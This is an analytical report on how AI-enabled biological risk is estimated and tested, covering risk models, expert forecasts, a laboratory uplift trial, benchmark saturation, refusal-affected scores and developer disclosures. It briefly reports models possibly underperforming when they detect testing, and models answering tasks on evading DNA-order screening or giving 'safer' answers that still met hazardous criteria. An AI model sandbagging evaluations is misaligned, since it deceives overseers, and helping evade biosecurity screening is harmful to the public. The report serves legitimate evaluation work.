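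The guess is reasonable, and leaving it out would also be a guess. When Righetti raised only the laboratory success rate of science graduates, to 10 per cent, the model's estimate was still below 10,000 deaths a year. When he also assumed that one graduate in a million would try each year, the estimate rose above 100,000. The effects of skill and willingness multiply, so an assessor who measures only skill could miss most of the change in risk.

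Another scenario adds AI that helps identify more dangerous viruses. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only a little more, to 1.3 per cent, but deaths rise to 52,000 a year, largely because he assumes each epidemic would kill 10 million people instead of 2.5 million.

### What the reviewers thought

Six subject-matter experts and five "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, reviewed the model. They read a draft and gave a low and a high value for each input. They then saw the overall estimate their inputs implied, and could give a different one if they thought the model was misleading. Finally, they saw one another's answers and could revise their own.

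The reviewers' median estimate of the annual risk was 0.1 per cent without the AI capabilities and 0.6 per cent with them, somewhat below Righetti's figures. They had read his estimates and reasoning before giving their own, so the agreement is weaker support for his figures than independent estimates would have been. They also differed widely on some inputs, where one reviewer's entire range lay above another's.

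The reviewers' ranges widened as they moved from estimating the number of actors to predicting epidemics and deaths. The median high estimate was about 10 times the median low estimate for the number of actors, 100 times for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 times for deaths. In Righetti's own results, the range is wide mainly because of uncertainty about how many trained biologists would want to do this and how bad the worst epidemics could be, neither of which is a fact about AI.

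### Asking experts for the answer directly

Another approach is to ask people to estimate the final risk and leave the intermediate reasoning to them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI had passed particular tests, and for some scenarios with safeguards in place.

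The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3 per cent. This rose to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25 per cent. That fell to 0.4 per cent if the leading models were required to stay closed, with protection against users who try to get round their refusals, and DNA suppliers were legally required to screen customers and orders. The experts thus expected these safeguards to remove most of the added risk, but the survey did not test whether they would.

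These figures are not directly comparable with Righetti's, because the survey counted larger epidemics and did not limit them to those caused by lone attackers. The two studies are also not independent, because Righetti used answers from this survey to help set several of his inputs.

The experts greatly underestimated how quickly AI would pass the tests. Most thought it would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, a few months after they answered. Taken literally, the survey with that result implied an annual risk of 1.5 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

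Later forecasters did not draw that conclusion. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a follow-up survey of 77 people, which the institute began after o3 had passed the test. The median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3 per cent. The two surveys questioned different groups, so the results don't show that anyone changed their mind. But they suggest that people can find the idea of a model passing a test more alarming when it seems far off than after it has happened. People who imagine AI beating virologists may also imagine it being far more capable in other ways.

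The follow-up also asked people to predict the Active Site results. Experts overestimated how much AI would help a novice in the laboratory, although they had underestimated how soon it would do well on a written test. In the study, 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks. Virologists made the least accurate prediction, with a median of 40 per cent, while superforecasters predicted 16 per cent. Any estimate of risk needs a view on how AI's performance on written tests relates to the help it gives novices in the laboratory, so both errors matter.

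When 65 of the forecasters returned after the trial, 26 had lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 had left it unchanged and nine had raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would estimate if a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without. The median estimate rose to 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold increase in laboratory success corresponded to only about a twofold increase in estimated risk. The smaller increase makes sense if attackers still face other obstacles. The survey also counted accidental outbreaks, which better-equipped attackers would not make more likely.

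### Compounding a small uplift

It is tempting to skip the experts and calculate the risk from a trial. Suppose that an assessor takes the pooled estimate from the Active Site trial, that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Suppose also, as a pure invention, that an attack has five independent steps and that AI helps equally with each. The combined effect is:

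- central estimate: 1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4
- low end: 0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22
- high end: 2.62⁵ ≈ 123

A modest advantage at each step becomes a fivefold advantage overall, but the uncertainty grows much faster. The estimate ranges from AI cutting the chance of a successful attack by more than three quarters to AI multiplying it by 123.

The high figure is often impossible, because no probability can exceed 100 per cent. If people without AI succeed at each step half the time, they complete all five about 3 per cent of the time. Help that multiplies the chance of success at each step by 1.4 would raise it to 70 per cent, and the overall chance to 17 per cent. Multiplying the chance at each step by 2.62 would give 131 per cent. Even perfect help could only multiply the overall chance by 32. A factor of 123 is possible only if the chance of success at each step starts below about 38 per cent.

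The range also assumes that the trial's error is the same at every step, because it uses either the low end for all five steps or the high end for all five. If researchers had measured each step separately with the same precision and found 1.4 each time, the errors would partly cancel and the range would shrink to about 1.3 to 22. But the trial gave only one pooled estimate, from one set of tasks, so it would be wrong to count it as five separate measurements.

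In practice, the steps are not independent either. Righetti's reviewers pointed out that people who succeed in the laboratory are probably better than most at overcoming practical obstacles, so he raised his estimates for novices to account for this.

The figure of 1.4 comes from laboratory tasks, which are only part of an attack. Nobody has measured whether it holds for other steps, such as getting materials or releasing a pathogen. It might be higher for steps that are mostly planning and close to 1 for steps that depend on money.

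### When the baseline matters more

Suppose better trials have narrowed the combined factor to between 3 and 10 (these numbers are also invented). An attempt without AI has a 1 per cent chance of success, so an attempt with AI has a 3 to 10 per cent chance. Nobody knows how often serious attempts happen, and estimates of the chance of one in a given year range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

The annual chance of a successful attack is then somewhere between 3 in a million and 1 in 1,000, a range of more than 300-fold. If a further trial showed that the uplift was exactly 5.4, the range would still be a hundredfold. If, without any new AI test, an intelligence agency established that the chance of an attempt was 1 in 1,000, the range would shrink to about threefold.

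Some real estimates have ranges at least as wide as the invented one for attempts. Righetti's interval for the share of trained biologists who would make an attempt in a given year runs from 0.03 to 3 per million, also a hundredfold difference. In the first round of Parry and colleagues' survey, the middle half of the forecasts of a major outbreak ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200. Righetti suggests that governments may be able to use private information to reduce the uncertainty about intent, which AI developers can hardly do alone.

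The baseline rate of attempts matters less when a developer wants to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one. The rate cancels out of that comparison unless the new model also makes people more willing to try. A government deciding whether the danger justifies an expensive safeguard needs an estimate of the rate, because its decision depends on the absolute level of risk.

### Attackers who adapt

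These difficulties are older than modern AI. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed its first bioterrorism assessment, which ranked 28 disease agents by risk. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a review by a committee of outside scientists, found mathematical and statistical mistakes, needlessly complicated models and a more basic problem with how the department represented terrorists.

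*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by five members of the committee, explains how the Department of Homeland Security estimated the risk. The department used an event tree, a branching diagram of possible events from the decision to attack through to the consequences. Experts assigned a probability to each branch, such as the choice of a target or a pathogen, much as they would for an earthquake or a nuclear reactor failure. The model then multiplied the probabilities along each path.

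Unlike an earthquake, an attacker may seek out the weakest target. Suppose that nine out of ten burglars in a town come in through the front door and one through a window. A model that treats the choice of entrance as random will predict that a perfect lock on every front door prevents 90 per cent of burglaries. The locks may prevent far fewer, because burglars who find the door locked can go round to the window. The probabilities were accurate before anyone fitted the locks, but burglars' choices depend on which entrances are locked.

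Parnell and colleagues also apply the argument to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts using the department's method would have given small probabilities to terrorists choosing the World Trade Center and to their using aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these probabilities together, and then by the number of deaths, would have made the risk look insignificant. This part of the argument goes a little too far, because any one detailed scenario is unlikely, and a sound model would add its risk to those of the many other scenarios terrorists might choose. The stronger objection to the method is that al-Qaeda chose its target and method because they served its aims, so the probability of each choice depended on the likely consequences.

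The committee wanted to use models to predict what an attacker would do, instead of asking experts for the odds. One proposed model treats the actions of both terrorists and the government as decisions, and everything else as chance. In another, the government invests in visible defences, the attacker responds to them, and the government then reacts to any attack with the resources it has. A third uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, but complained in its formal response that some went well beyond a review of methods.

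The criticism applies to AI in two ways. If a safeguard on one model stops a determined person, they may switch to another model. When AI makes one route easier, more people may choose it. Righetti accounts for this only roughly, by doubling the chance that some people try. Otherwise, Righetti treats motivation as the kind of fixed input the committee objected to.

Models of clever attackers depend on knowing what the attacker wants. That may be feasible for an organisation with stated aims, but is much harder for an unknown individual. Righetti also cites evidence that terrorists are often poor strategists. If so, a model that assumes they make the best available choice would exaggerate the threat. For lone attackers, it is probably safer to run both kinds of model and see whether the results differ.

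### Numbers or words

A numerical model makes its assumptions visible. Anyone who thinks Righetti has overestimated how willing graduates are to attempt mass murder can adjust that input and see how much the result changes. An assessor who writes only that the risk is "low but increasing" may be making the same assumption without anyone noticing, and two people can agree on that phrase while their estimates differ a hundredfold. Numbers also allow comparison with other dangers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation criticised the DHS process for not showing how worried people should be about bioterrorism compared with other forms of terrorism or infectious disease.

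But Parnell and colleagues found that the department's models of how disease spreads needed more detailed data than existed for any agent on its list, which made the results look more precise than they were. Forecasts of rare events are also almost impossible to check. If the true annual risk of a major outbreak is 0.3 per cent, there is a 94 per cent chance that 20 years will pass without one. If the risk is five times as high, the chance is still 74 per cent, so 20 years without a major outbreak would hardly show which estimate was right.

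A written assessment can include things that a model with six inputs leaves out, such as a new extremist movement or a change in how laboratories buy equipment. According to Righetti, this is one reason some specialists favour "semi-quantitative" assessment of terrorism, which gives numbers along with an explanation of what they omit. That seems the right balance for AI too, provided that the numbers are given as ranges and the assessor identifies the inputs that rest on judgement.

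Relying on a single figure is riskiest when a decision depends on a fixed threshold. OpenAI's safety framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Righetti concludes that his first AI scenario would meet this definition. His median of 14,000 deaths a year is well above the threshold, but his interval starts at about 1,200, which is barely above it. Biological tests can't determine which part of the range should count, so whoever sets the rule has to choose.

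## Why do assessments go out of date so quickly?

Whoever sets the rule will also be working from evidence about older AI systems, for three reasons. Developers release new models before researchers have finished studying the last ones. Models become more useful after release as people connect them to new tools or learn to get better results from them. Benchmarks also saturate, meaning models score so high on a test that it can no longer be used to distinguish between them. Repeating a trial with newer models would update its results, but repeating a saturated benchmark would not show how the newer models differ.

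### The calendar of one trial

The Active Site trial found no significant benefit from AI for novices in a laboratory. Its results were soon about an earlier generation of AI, even though Hong and colleagues gave participants new models as they were released. They published six months after the last session, which is quick for a randomised trial.

| Date | The trial | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
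| 26 June 2025 | First session | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, o3, GPT-4.5 |
| 7 August 2025 | Session 28 of 39 | GPT-5 arrives (index score 150) |
| 18 August 2025 | Session 35, in the final week | Claude Opus 4.1 arrives |
| 18 February 2026 | Publication | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in use by early April |
| September 2026 | | GPT-6 Astra arrives (index score 167) |
| November 2026 | Reanalysis of the chat transcripts | GPT-6.2 Astra arrives |

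The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. The points have no natural meaning, but GPT-4, released in March 2023, is a useful reference point, with a score of about 126 in Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The 17-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, whose score is from Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is about 70 per cent of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. For more than two-thirds of the trial, participants did not even have GPT-5.

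Some of the trial's findings will last longer than others. The internet group's success rate does not depend on any AI model, so it remains a useful estimate of what novices can do without one. A finding that AI helps also lasts fairly well, because later models will probably help at least as much unless developers restrict them. The finding that AI made little difference, which reassured people, goes out of date quickly because later models may help more.

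However, a new release doesn't always bring new biological ability. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biology.

Much of the delay comes after publication. A participant at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable said that the research shaping policy in 2025 used models that were already about two years old when it was published, and that policymakers took another year to absorb it. Faster trials would shorten only the delay before publication.

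### Abilities that appear after release

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best possible performance through prompts, tools or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between that performance and what a particular test found. A model can therefore become more capable in practice without its developer changing it.

A model can score below its ability because of trivial mistakes. When SecureBio tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model reasoned well about biology but sometimes lost marks for errors such as indenting a script wrongly. Software that checked each script before submission could probably recover many of those marks. Access to specialised tools may matter more, since the Frontier Model Forum warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents and biological tools together may create risks that neither presents to the same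 degree alone.

Hong and colleagues expected new tools to make their results outdated. They report that since the trial, newer biology-specific systems such as Biomni Lab have made far fewer errors in the kind of DNA analysis that the chatbots often got wrong. It is still unknown whether novices would succeed more often with such a system.

People may also get better at using AI, though there was little sign in the trial of this happening quickly. Participants had four hours of training in using language models and then eight weeks to practise. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

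Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently or underperform, so they can score low on tasks they are already able to do.

### When a benchmark stops being informative

Saturation is common. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of it in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. In biology, OpenAI's *LifeSciBench* describes BixBench, a 2025 test of data analysis for AI agents, as mostly saturated.

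A benchmark can also be partly saturated, with some tasks that every leading model passes and others on which the models still differ. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, used item response theory to tell these tasks apart. This statistical method from educational testing estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability at the same time.

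The analyst starts with a grid that records which models passed which tasks. Neither difficulty nor ability is known in advance, and each depends on the other: a task is hard if able models fail it, and a model is able if it passes hard tasks. The analyst therefore looks for the set of difficulties and abilities that, taken together, would make the observed grid most likely. In a common version of the method, the chance that a model passes a task is:

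*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability.

Suppose that an older model has an ability of 2 and a newer one an ability of 3. They attempt three tasks (the numbers are invented):

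| Task | Difficulty (*b*) | Discrimination (*a*) | Older model passes | Newer model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 1 | 98 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Hard | 2.5 | 1 | 38 per cent | 62 per cent |
| Hard but badly worded | 2.5 | 0.2 | 48 per cent | 52 per cent |

The easy task is almost useless for telling which model is better. The badly worded task is as hard as the other hard one but only slightly more useful than the easy one, because success on it depends mostly on luck. A benchmark made up of badly worded tasks could therefore be a poor measure of progress even if the best scores were far below the maximum.

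Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks are no longer informative. A "discriminating frontier" of tasks still separates the models, and recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that theory links to real-world risk. An average score can conceal these gains. Suppose every leading model passes the same 80 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, and a new model raises the number of passes on the other 20 from 5 to 15. The overall score rises only from 85 to 95 per cent, although the success rate on the 20 tasks that still separate the models has tripled.

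The link to real-world risk is still theoretical. Item response theory can show that a task is hard for models, but a person has to judge whether it would be an important obstacle for an attacker. The method also depends on an assumption about how many abilities a benchmark measures. Ai2, an American AI research institute, used a version that allows for several abilities and found that a test of social bias, usually grouped with safety benchmarks, mainly tracked general reasoning. Results on WMDP, the set of questions about hazardous knowledge, also followed a different pattern from those on most of the safety benchmarks. A single estimate of "ability" may therefore combine things an assessor would want to measure separately.

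Developers are replacing saturated tests with harder ones. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several that OpenAI recently introduced. In one, called Bio-Probe, a model gets the background to an experiment and estimates how likely the result is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics for the test, so a model can't have read the answers during training. But with only 21 experiments, the test can detect only large differences between models. Scores on a new test also can't show a trend until someone runs older models on it.

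### An index that refusals can lower

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes its Bio Capabilities Index, an attempt to follow the trend. The index combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one score, using the same method as the Epoch index. The benchmarks cover skills from solving laboratory problems to writing code for laboratory equipment. The index is part of a public dashboard that SecureBio launched in June 2026, with results from nine companies over more than three years.

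The scores have risen clearly across generations of models, but some newer models score lower than older ones from the same family. SecureBio attributes the lower scores to safeguards that make the newer models refuse risky questions. A refusal earns no marks, so the score falls even if the model's knowledge has grown.

In an extreme case from SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of a set of questions about dangerous human pathogens, so it would score below 10 per cent if refusals counted as failures. GPT-5.5 refused almost none and scored 65 per cent. But on the few questions Opus 4 answered, it did better than GPT-5.5 did on the whole set.

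Leaving refusals out of the calculation, as SecureBio does for its "refusal-corrected" scores, can also distort the result, because the questions a model answers are not a random sample. They may be the milder ones, which may also be easier. Because nine-tenths of the test is missing, the score can't show whether Opus 4 really had more knowledge.

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model, to approved organisations in October 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights, or trained parameters, as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who can use it. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent of the questions and got 78.3 per cent right, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2 per cent and got 63.3 per cent right.

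Dividing each score by the share of questions answered gives about 86 per cent for GPT-Rosalind-6 and 89 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. This correction is rough, because the scores use the most common of 32 answers to each question, but it suggests that refusals explain the whole 15-point gap, as expected from two copies of the same model.

OpenAI also calculates a score that treats every refusal as a correct answer, in case safety training is hiding knowledge. This raises GPT-Rosalind-6's score from 78.3 to 85.0 per cent, past the 80 per cent that OpenAI takes as a sign of high capability. Counting refusals as correct seems the safer choice when testing what a model could do, but it would be the wrong choice when testing what the public can get from the model, because a refusal that users can't get around is then a success.

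A model may still help with a request after refusing it. On one protein-design task, GPT-5.5 refused in every run but still earned marks, because it then offered a "safer" alternative that met many of the criteria for the original request. A tester who counted only refusals would have concluded that the model gave no help.

### A score belongs to a configuration

A tester examines a model together with its tools, safeguards, prompts and number of attempts. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026), a Microsoft paper about AI products in general, argues that a result applies to one versioned configuration. Anyone who wants to apply it to another has to explain what has changed and why the result should still hold.

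Small differences in the tools available to models can make a comparison of their scores unfair. Infobae reports that OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on World Class Bio, a SecureBio test of rare expert knowledge, from 61.6 to 59.2 per cent. The model had been able to search the web during the original test, while the models it was compared with had not.

Safeguards can make a much bigger difference. SecureBio received several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared one underlying model. An early variant, with the separate filters for biological content switched off, rarely refused the tasks in a benchmark about evading the safety checks on DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout. All these results accurately describe "GPT-6.2 Astra", so a model's name is not enough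 to identify what someone tested.

The software that connects a model to its tools, often called a harness, matters too. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that mixes routine research tasks with concealed hazards. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that refusals of the routine tasks ranged from 7 to 74 per cent across 16 combinations of model and harness. Since both the models and the harnesses varied, the range does not show how much of the difference came from the harness.

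The number of attempts a model gets is easy to overlook. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem each time, and the attempts are independent, it has an 89 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. The extra attempts help most when the user can recognise the right answer, as an expert may be able to, or a novice with a quick way of checking. Someone who has to try each answer in a laboratory gains much less. A test that allows one attempt could therefore give a roughly accurate estimate of how much the model helps a novice working in a laboratory, but greatly underestimate how much it helps a specialist at a computer.

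Configurations also change after release, often without a new model name. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark of 542 prompts, some of which models should refuse and others they should answer. Over about three months, as SecureBio was finishing the work, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous prompts rose by almost 30 per cent, with no loss of helpfulness on the benign ones. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began refusing fewer hazardous prompts, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed.

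Changes are less dramatic in most months. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers 6 October to 5 November 2026, when most models' results stayed flat. The exception was an Anthropic model that suddenly went from answering about 37 per cent of the benign prompts to answering 57 per cent. Most of the models didn't need frequent checks that month, but nobody could have known in advance which one would change.

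### Once the weights are public

A developer can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers. It can't do this after releasing the weights, because anyone can then alter the model, train it further on biological data, connect it to new tools and keep using old copies. An assessment before an open-weight release therefore has to cover what other people could turn the model into. The developer can try some of these changes itself and record the best performance it finds, but it can't test techniques that don't exist yet.

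SecureBio estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were only about four months behind the most capable closed models. Even before anyone altered it, the best-scoring open-weight model refused fewer than half of the hazardous prompts in BioTIER.

With a four-month lag, open-weight models can match those tested in a slow study before its results are published. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, near the end of the Active Site trial. If the same lag applied then, open-weight models of similar ability would have appeared by about December, two months before the trial's publication. By the time the results were published, people may have been able to download something comparable to the trial's unfiltered models, even though those models might seem unrepresentative of commercial chatbots.

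The estimate is based on tests, and open-weight models may be further behind in practical use. Running a large model also takes expensive computers, though a user can rent them. Still, a conclusion that a closed model is safe because of its safeguards is probably reliable for months rather than years, since a determined user will eventually have an open-weight alternative.

### Testing more often

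Researchers can keep assessments current by repeating the tests. Item response theory can greatly reduce the number of questions this takes, because once researchers know how difficult each question is, they can skip those that would add little information. In adaptive testing, a computer chooses each question to suit the current estimate of the model's ability, updates the estimate after each answer, and stops when the estimate is precise enough.

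*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tried estimating benchmark scores from fewer questions, using 192 models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total. On several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score, which cut the number of questions by 97 to 99 per cent. None of the benchmarks was specifically about biology, but the method should work for any large set of questions with clear right answers.

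No statistical method will let a trial with ten novices replace one with 153, like the Active Site trial. The tests that are easiest to repeat also tend to be the least informative about practical help, so an assessor who relies on them could have up-to-date results that don't measure what matters.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly signalling a dangerous change, an assessor who runs it every month has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The assessor can reduce that chance by confirming each alarm with a second test, but this slows the response to real alarms.

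### Fast proxies and forecasts

Another remedy is to find a quick measurement that predicts the result of a slow study. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests one candidate, the way models solve easy problems. Two models may both get the right answer, but one may reach it more directly.

The researchers recreated saturation using past models. They took questions that the three best models of one half-year had all answered correctly, and collected correct solutions to the same questions from the next half-year's models. A language model then compared pairs of solutions and judged which showed more ability. The researchers used these judgements to predict how well the newer models would do on harder questions that the judge had not seen.

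The comparisons reduced the average squared error by a factor of 5.3, which means the typical error fell by a factor of about 2.3. Even this improvement was measured against a weak alternative, which assumed that every new model was exactly as able as the average older one.

Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A proxy's standard for a capable solution comes from past models, so it is most likely to fail when a new kind of model appears, which is when an early warning would be most useful. The study covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, but did not test biology separately.

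Calibrating a proxy against laboratory trials would be harder still. Researchers would need several trials, with models of different ability, to learn how scores on a quick test relate to success in the laboratory. They have one large trial, with very few successes, and one small pilot, and almost any relationship would fit those results.

A more modest approach is to retest the steps where AI advice went wrong. The reanalysis of the Active Site transcripts identified specific mistakes in choosing DNA and methods. Checking whether a new model still makes them takes far less time than running another trial. If the new model doesn't make them, assessors have a reason to think the old result is out of date. They still won't know how many more novices would finish, because hands-on difficulties remain.

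Assessors can use forecasts while researchers prepare the next trial, but experts have so far underestimated AI on written tests and overestimated it in the laboratory. Because these errors run in opposite directions, assessors can't correct for them by adjusting every forecast the same way. Forecasts are probably most useful for deciding which study to run next, where a mistake would do less harm than in a decision about release.

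### Margins and expiry dates

A safety margin allows for changes that the assessor has not measured. The developer acts before a model reaches the threshold, at a point that depends on how much the system could improve before the next test:

latest score + (expected gain per month × months until the next test) + allowance for weak elicitation < threshold

Suppose the threshold is 80 and a model scores 62. Better tools and prompts add 1.5 points a month, and the assessor allows 6 points for abilities the test failed to draw out. If the next test is six months away, the total is 77, and the model is within the limit. If the test slips by three months, the total becomes 81.5, which exceeds the limit. A rule like this has an advantage over a threshold alone because it makes the effect of delay explicit.

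OpenAI's practice of counting refusals as correct answers works as a margin of this sort, and it changed whether GPT-Rosalind-6 crossed the threshold. Most other allowances would be guesses. Progress also comes in jumps, and a margin based on a steady monthly gain would have been too small when reasoning models arrived. A very wide margin avoids this problem but restricts models that are useful to ordinary biologists. A margin below expert level is no longer possible on most written biology tests, because leading models have already passed that level.

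Expiry dates limit how long anyone can rely on a result. Palia and colleagues propose that important decisions should expire when specified parts of the product or its surroundings change, and that someone should record in advance which changes call for a new review. For a biological assessment, those changes might include a new tool, a change in safeguards, a better way to elicit the model's abilities, or the existence of an open-weight model of similar ability.

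A rule that required reassessment only after new training would have missed GPT-Rosalind-6, which had no new training but refused about a third as many hazardous questions as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did publish new test results in this case. A fixed expiry date catches changes that nobody thought to list as triggers, but it may come months too late, so using both triggers and a date works better than using either alone.

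Both depend on someone having the staff to repeat the assessment. If a hundred assessments expire in the same quarter and only a few teams can redo them, those teams will probably renew old conclusions in a hurry. Palia and colleagues warn that their own proposal could become "compliance theater" if it rewards people for completing forms instead of for sound reasoning. They suggest continuing to allow "insufficient evidence" as an answer, which would at least let an overworked assessor be honest. An open-weight model cannot be recalled when its assessment expires, although the expiry can still serve as a warning to users and inform decisions about the next release.

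## What do developers publish about their biological tests?

To decide whether an old result still applies, an assessor has to know how the developer got it. For most models, the main account of the tests is the system card or a similar report, which the developer writes itself. These reports vary widely in how informative they are.

### What a score needs around it

If developers report only that a model scored 60 per cent on a biology benchmark, readers can't tell whether to worry. They first need to know the threat model, because good advice on basic laboratory technique matters more if the feared attacker is a novice than if they are a trained virologist. They also need a sample question to see how hard the test is and how closely it resembles anything an attacker would have to do.

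Scoring rules can greatly change a model's test score. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a small open-weight model for writing code. The model scored 69.5 per cent on Meta's own test of practical laboratory knowledge when each question had one right answer, but 28.7 per cent on a version where several answers could be right.

A test score also depends on how the developer counts unfinished attempts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the first open-weight model from Reflection, a new AI developer. Beam passed 23 of 28 completed attempts at a DNA design task, or 82 per cent. Reflection left out two attempts that ran out of time. Counting them as failures would have lowered the score to 77 per cent. Either rule is defensible, and Reflection published the numbers readers need to calculate the score both ways.

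A reader also needs a baseline, usually the score of human experts, and some idea of how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. On a task about evading the safety checks on DNA orders, Beam averaged 27.9 per cent, but 51.6 per cent when only the best of three attempts at each problem counted. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) suggest publishing both the average and the maximum in most cases.

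Developers should report which safeguards were on during a test, because readers can't safely guess how the safeguards affected the results. In two chemical and biological tests of OpenAI's o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the training used to remove refusals may have made the model less capable.

Lastly, readers need to know the result's margin of error and which score would change the developer's plans. If the developer has not stated that score in advance, it can describe almost any result as reassuring.

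### Eight developers in June 2025

Epoch AI's review, by Ho and Berg, passed a model if its developer reported biological tests and gave at least a line or two about the methods and results. Four of the eight developers did not meet even this low standard. xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing to show whether they had run any biological tests. xAI came closest, saying in a draft policy that it had "examined utilizing" four tests.

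The other four developers differed widely in how much they published. Anthropic described ten biological tests of Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind reported five for Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly multiple-choice. Meta said that it had tested Llama 4 but gave almost no details. Anthropic's account had grown from a few paragraphs to more than ten pages in about 15 months, while OpenAI's was shorter than its accounts for o1 and o3-mini.

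The review measured only what companies published, and their testing may have been better or worse than their publications suggest. Ho and Berg also couldn't compare models from different companies on most tests. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini was about as capable overall as Claude Opus 4, but outsiders didn't know how it would have done in Anthropic's trial, in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon.

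Outsiders could catch mistakes when a test was public. Anthropic's report described the Virology Capabilities Test as saturated because the model had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg pointed out that the highest score at the time was only 43.8 per cent.

Some companies have since published more. Meta's report on its coding model gives results for ten sets of questions, along with the test settings and scores for three rival models. OpenAI now says which score on one test it treats as a sign of high capability, whereas in 2025 it gave no clear threshold for any single test. Anthropic reports each group's average score in its 2026 trial with trained biologists, so readers can see the gap without interpreting a multiplier.

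Outsiders have also supplied some figures for developers that published none in 2025. Reflection ran the same biology tests on models from Alibaba and DeepSeek as on its own. On a test about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, all 13 models beat the experts' reference score of 31 per cent. These results are useful, but Reflection was comparing its competitors with its own product, and it could not describe tests those competitors had run privately.

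Meta's case is also a reason for some caution about the trend. Its detailed report covers a model with 32 billion parameters that scored at or below its rivals on almost every biology test, and a company risks very little by being open about a model like that.

### A threshold of 125 per cent

The report on Claude Opus 4 contains a good example of how one missing detail can make a result hard to interpret. In Anthropic's planning trial, people with only the internet had a baseline score of 25 per cent. According to Ho and Berg, Anthropic defined uplift as a multiple of that baseline and said that a fivefold uplift would mean "significant additional risk". The threshold score would then be:

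5 × 25 per cent = 125 per cent

If scores can't exceed 100 per cent, the largest possible uplift is fourfold, so no model could reach the threshold, however dangerous it was.

One possible explanation is that the marking scheme allows scores above 100 per cent, as Ho and Berg suggest. Another is that the multiple applies to something other than the score, such as the odds of success. Multiplying the odds by five would raise a 25 per cent chance (odds of one to three) to 62.5 per cent (odds of five to three), which a model could reach. These explanations imply very different levels of danger.

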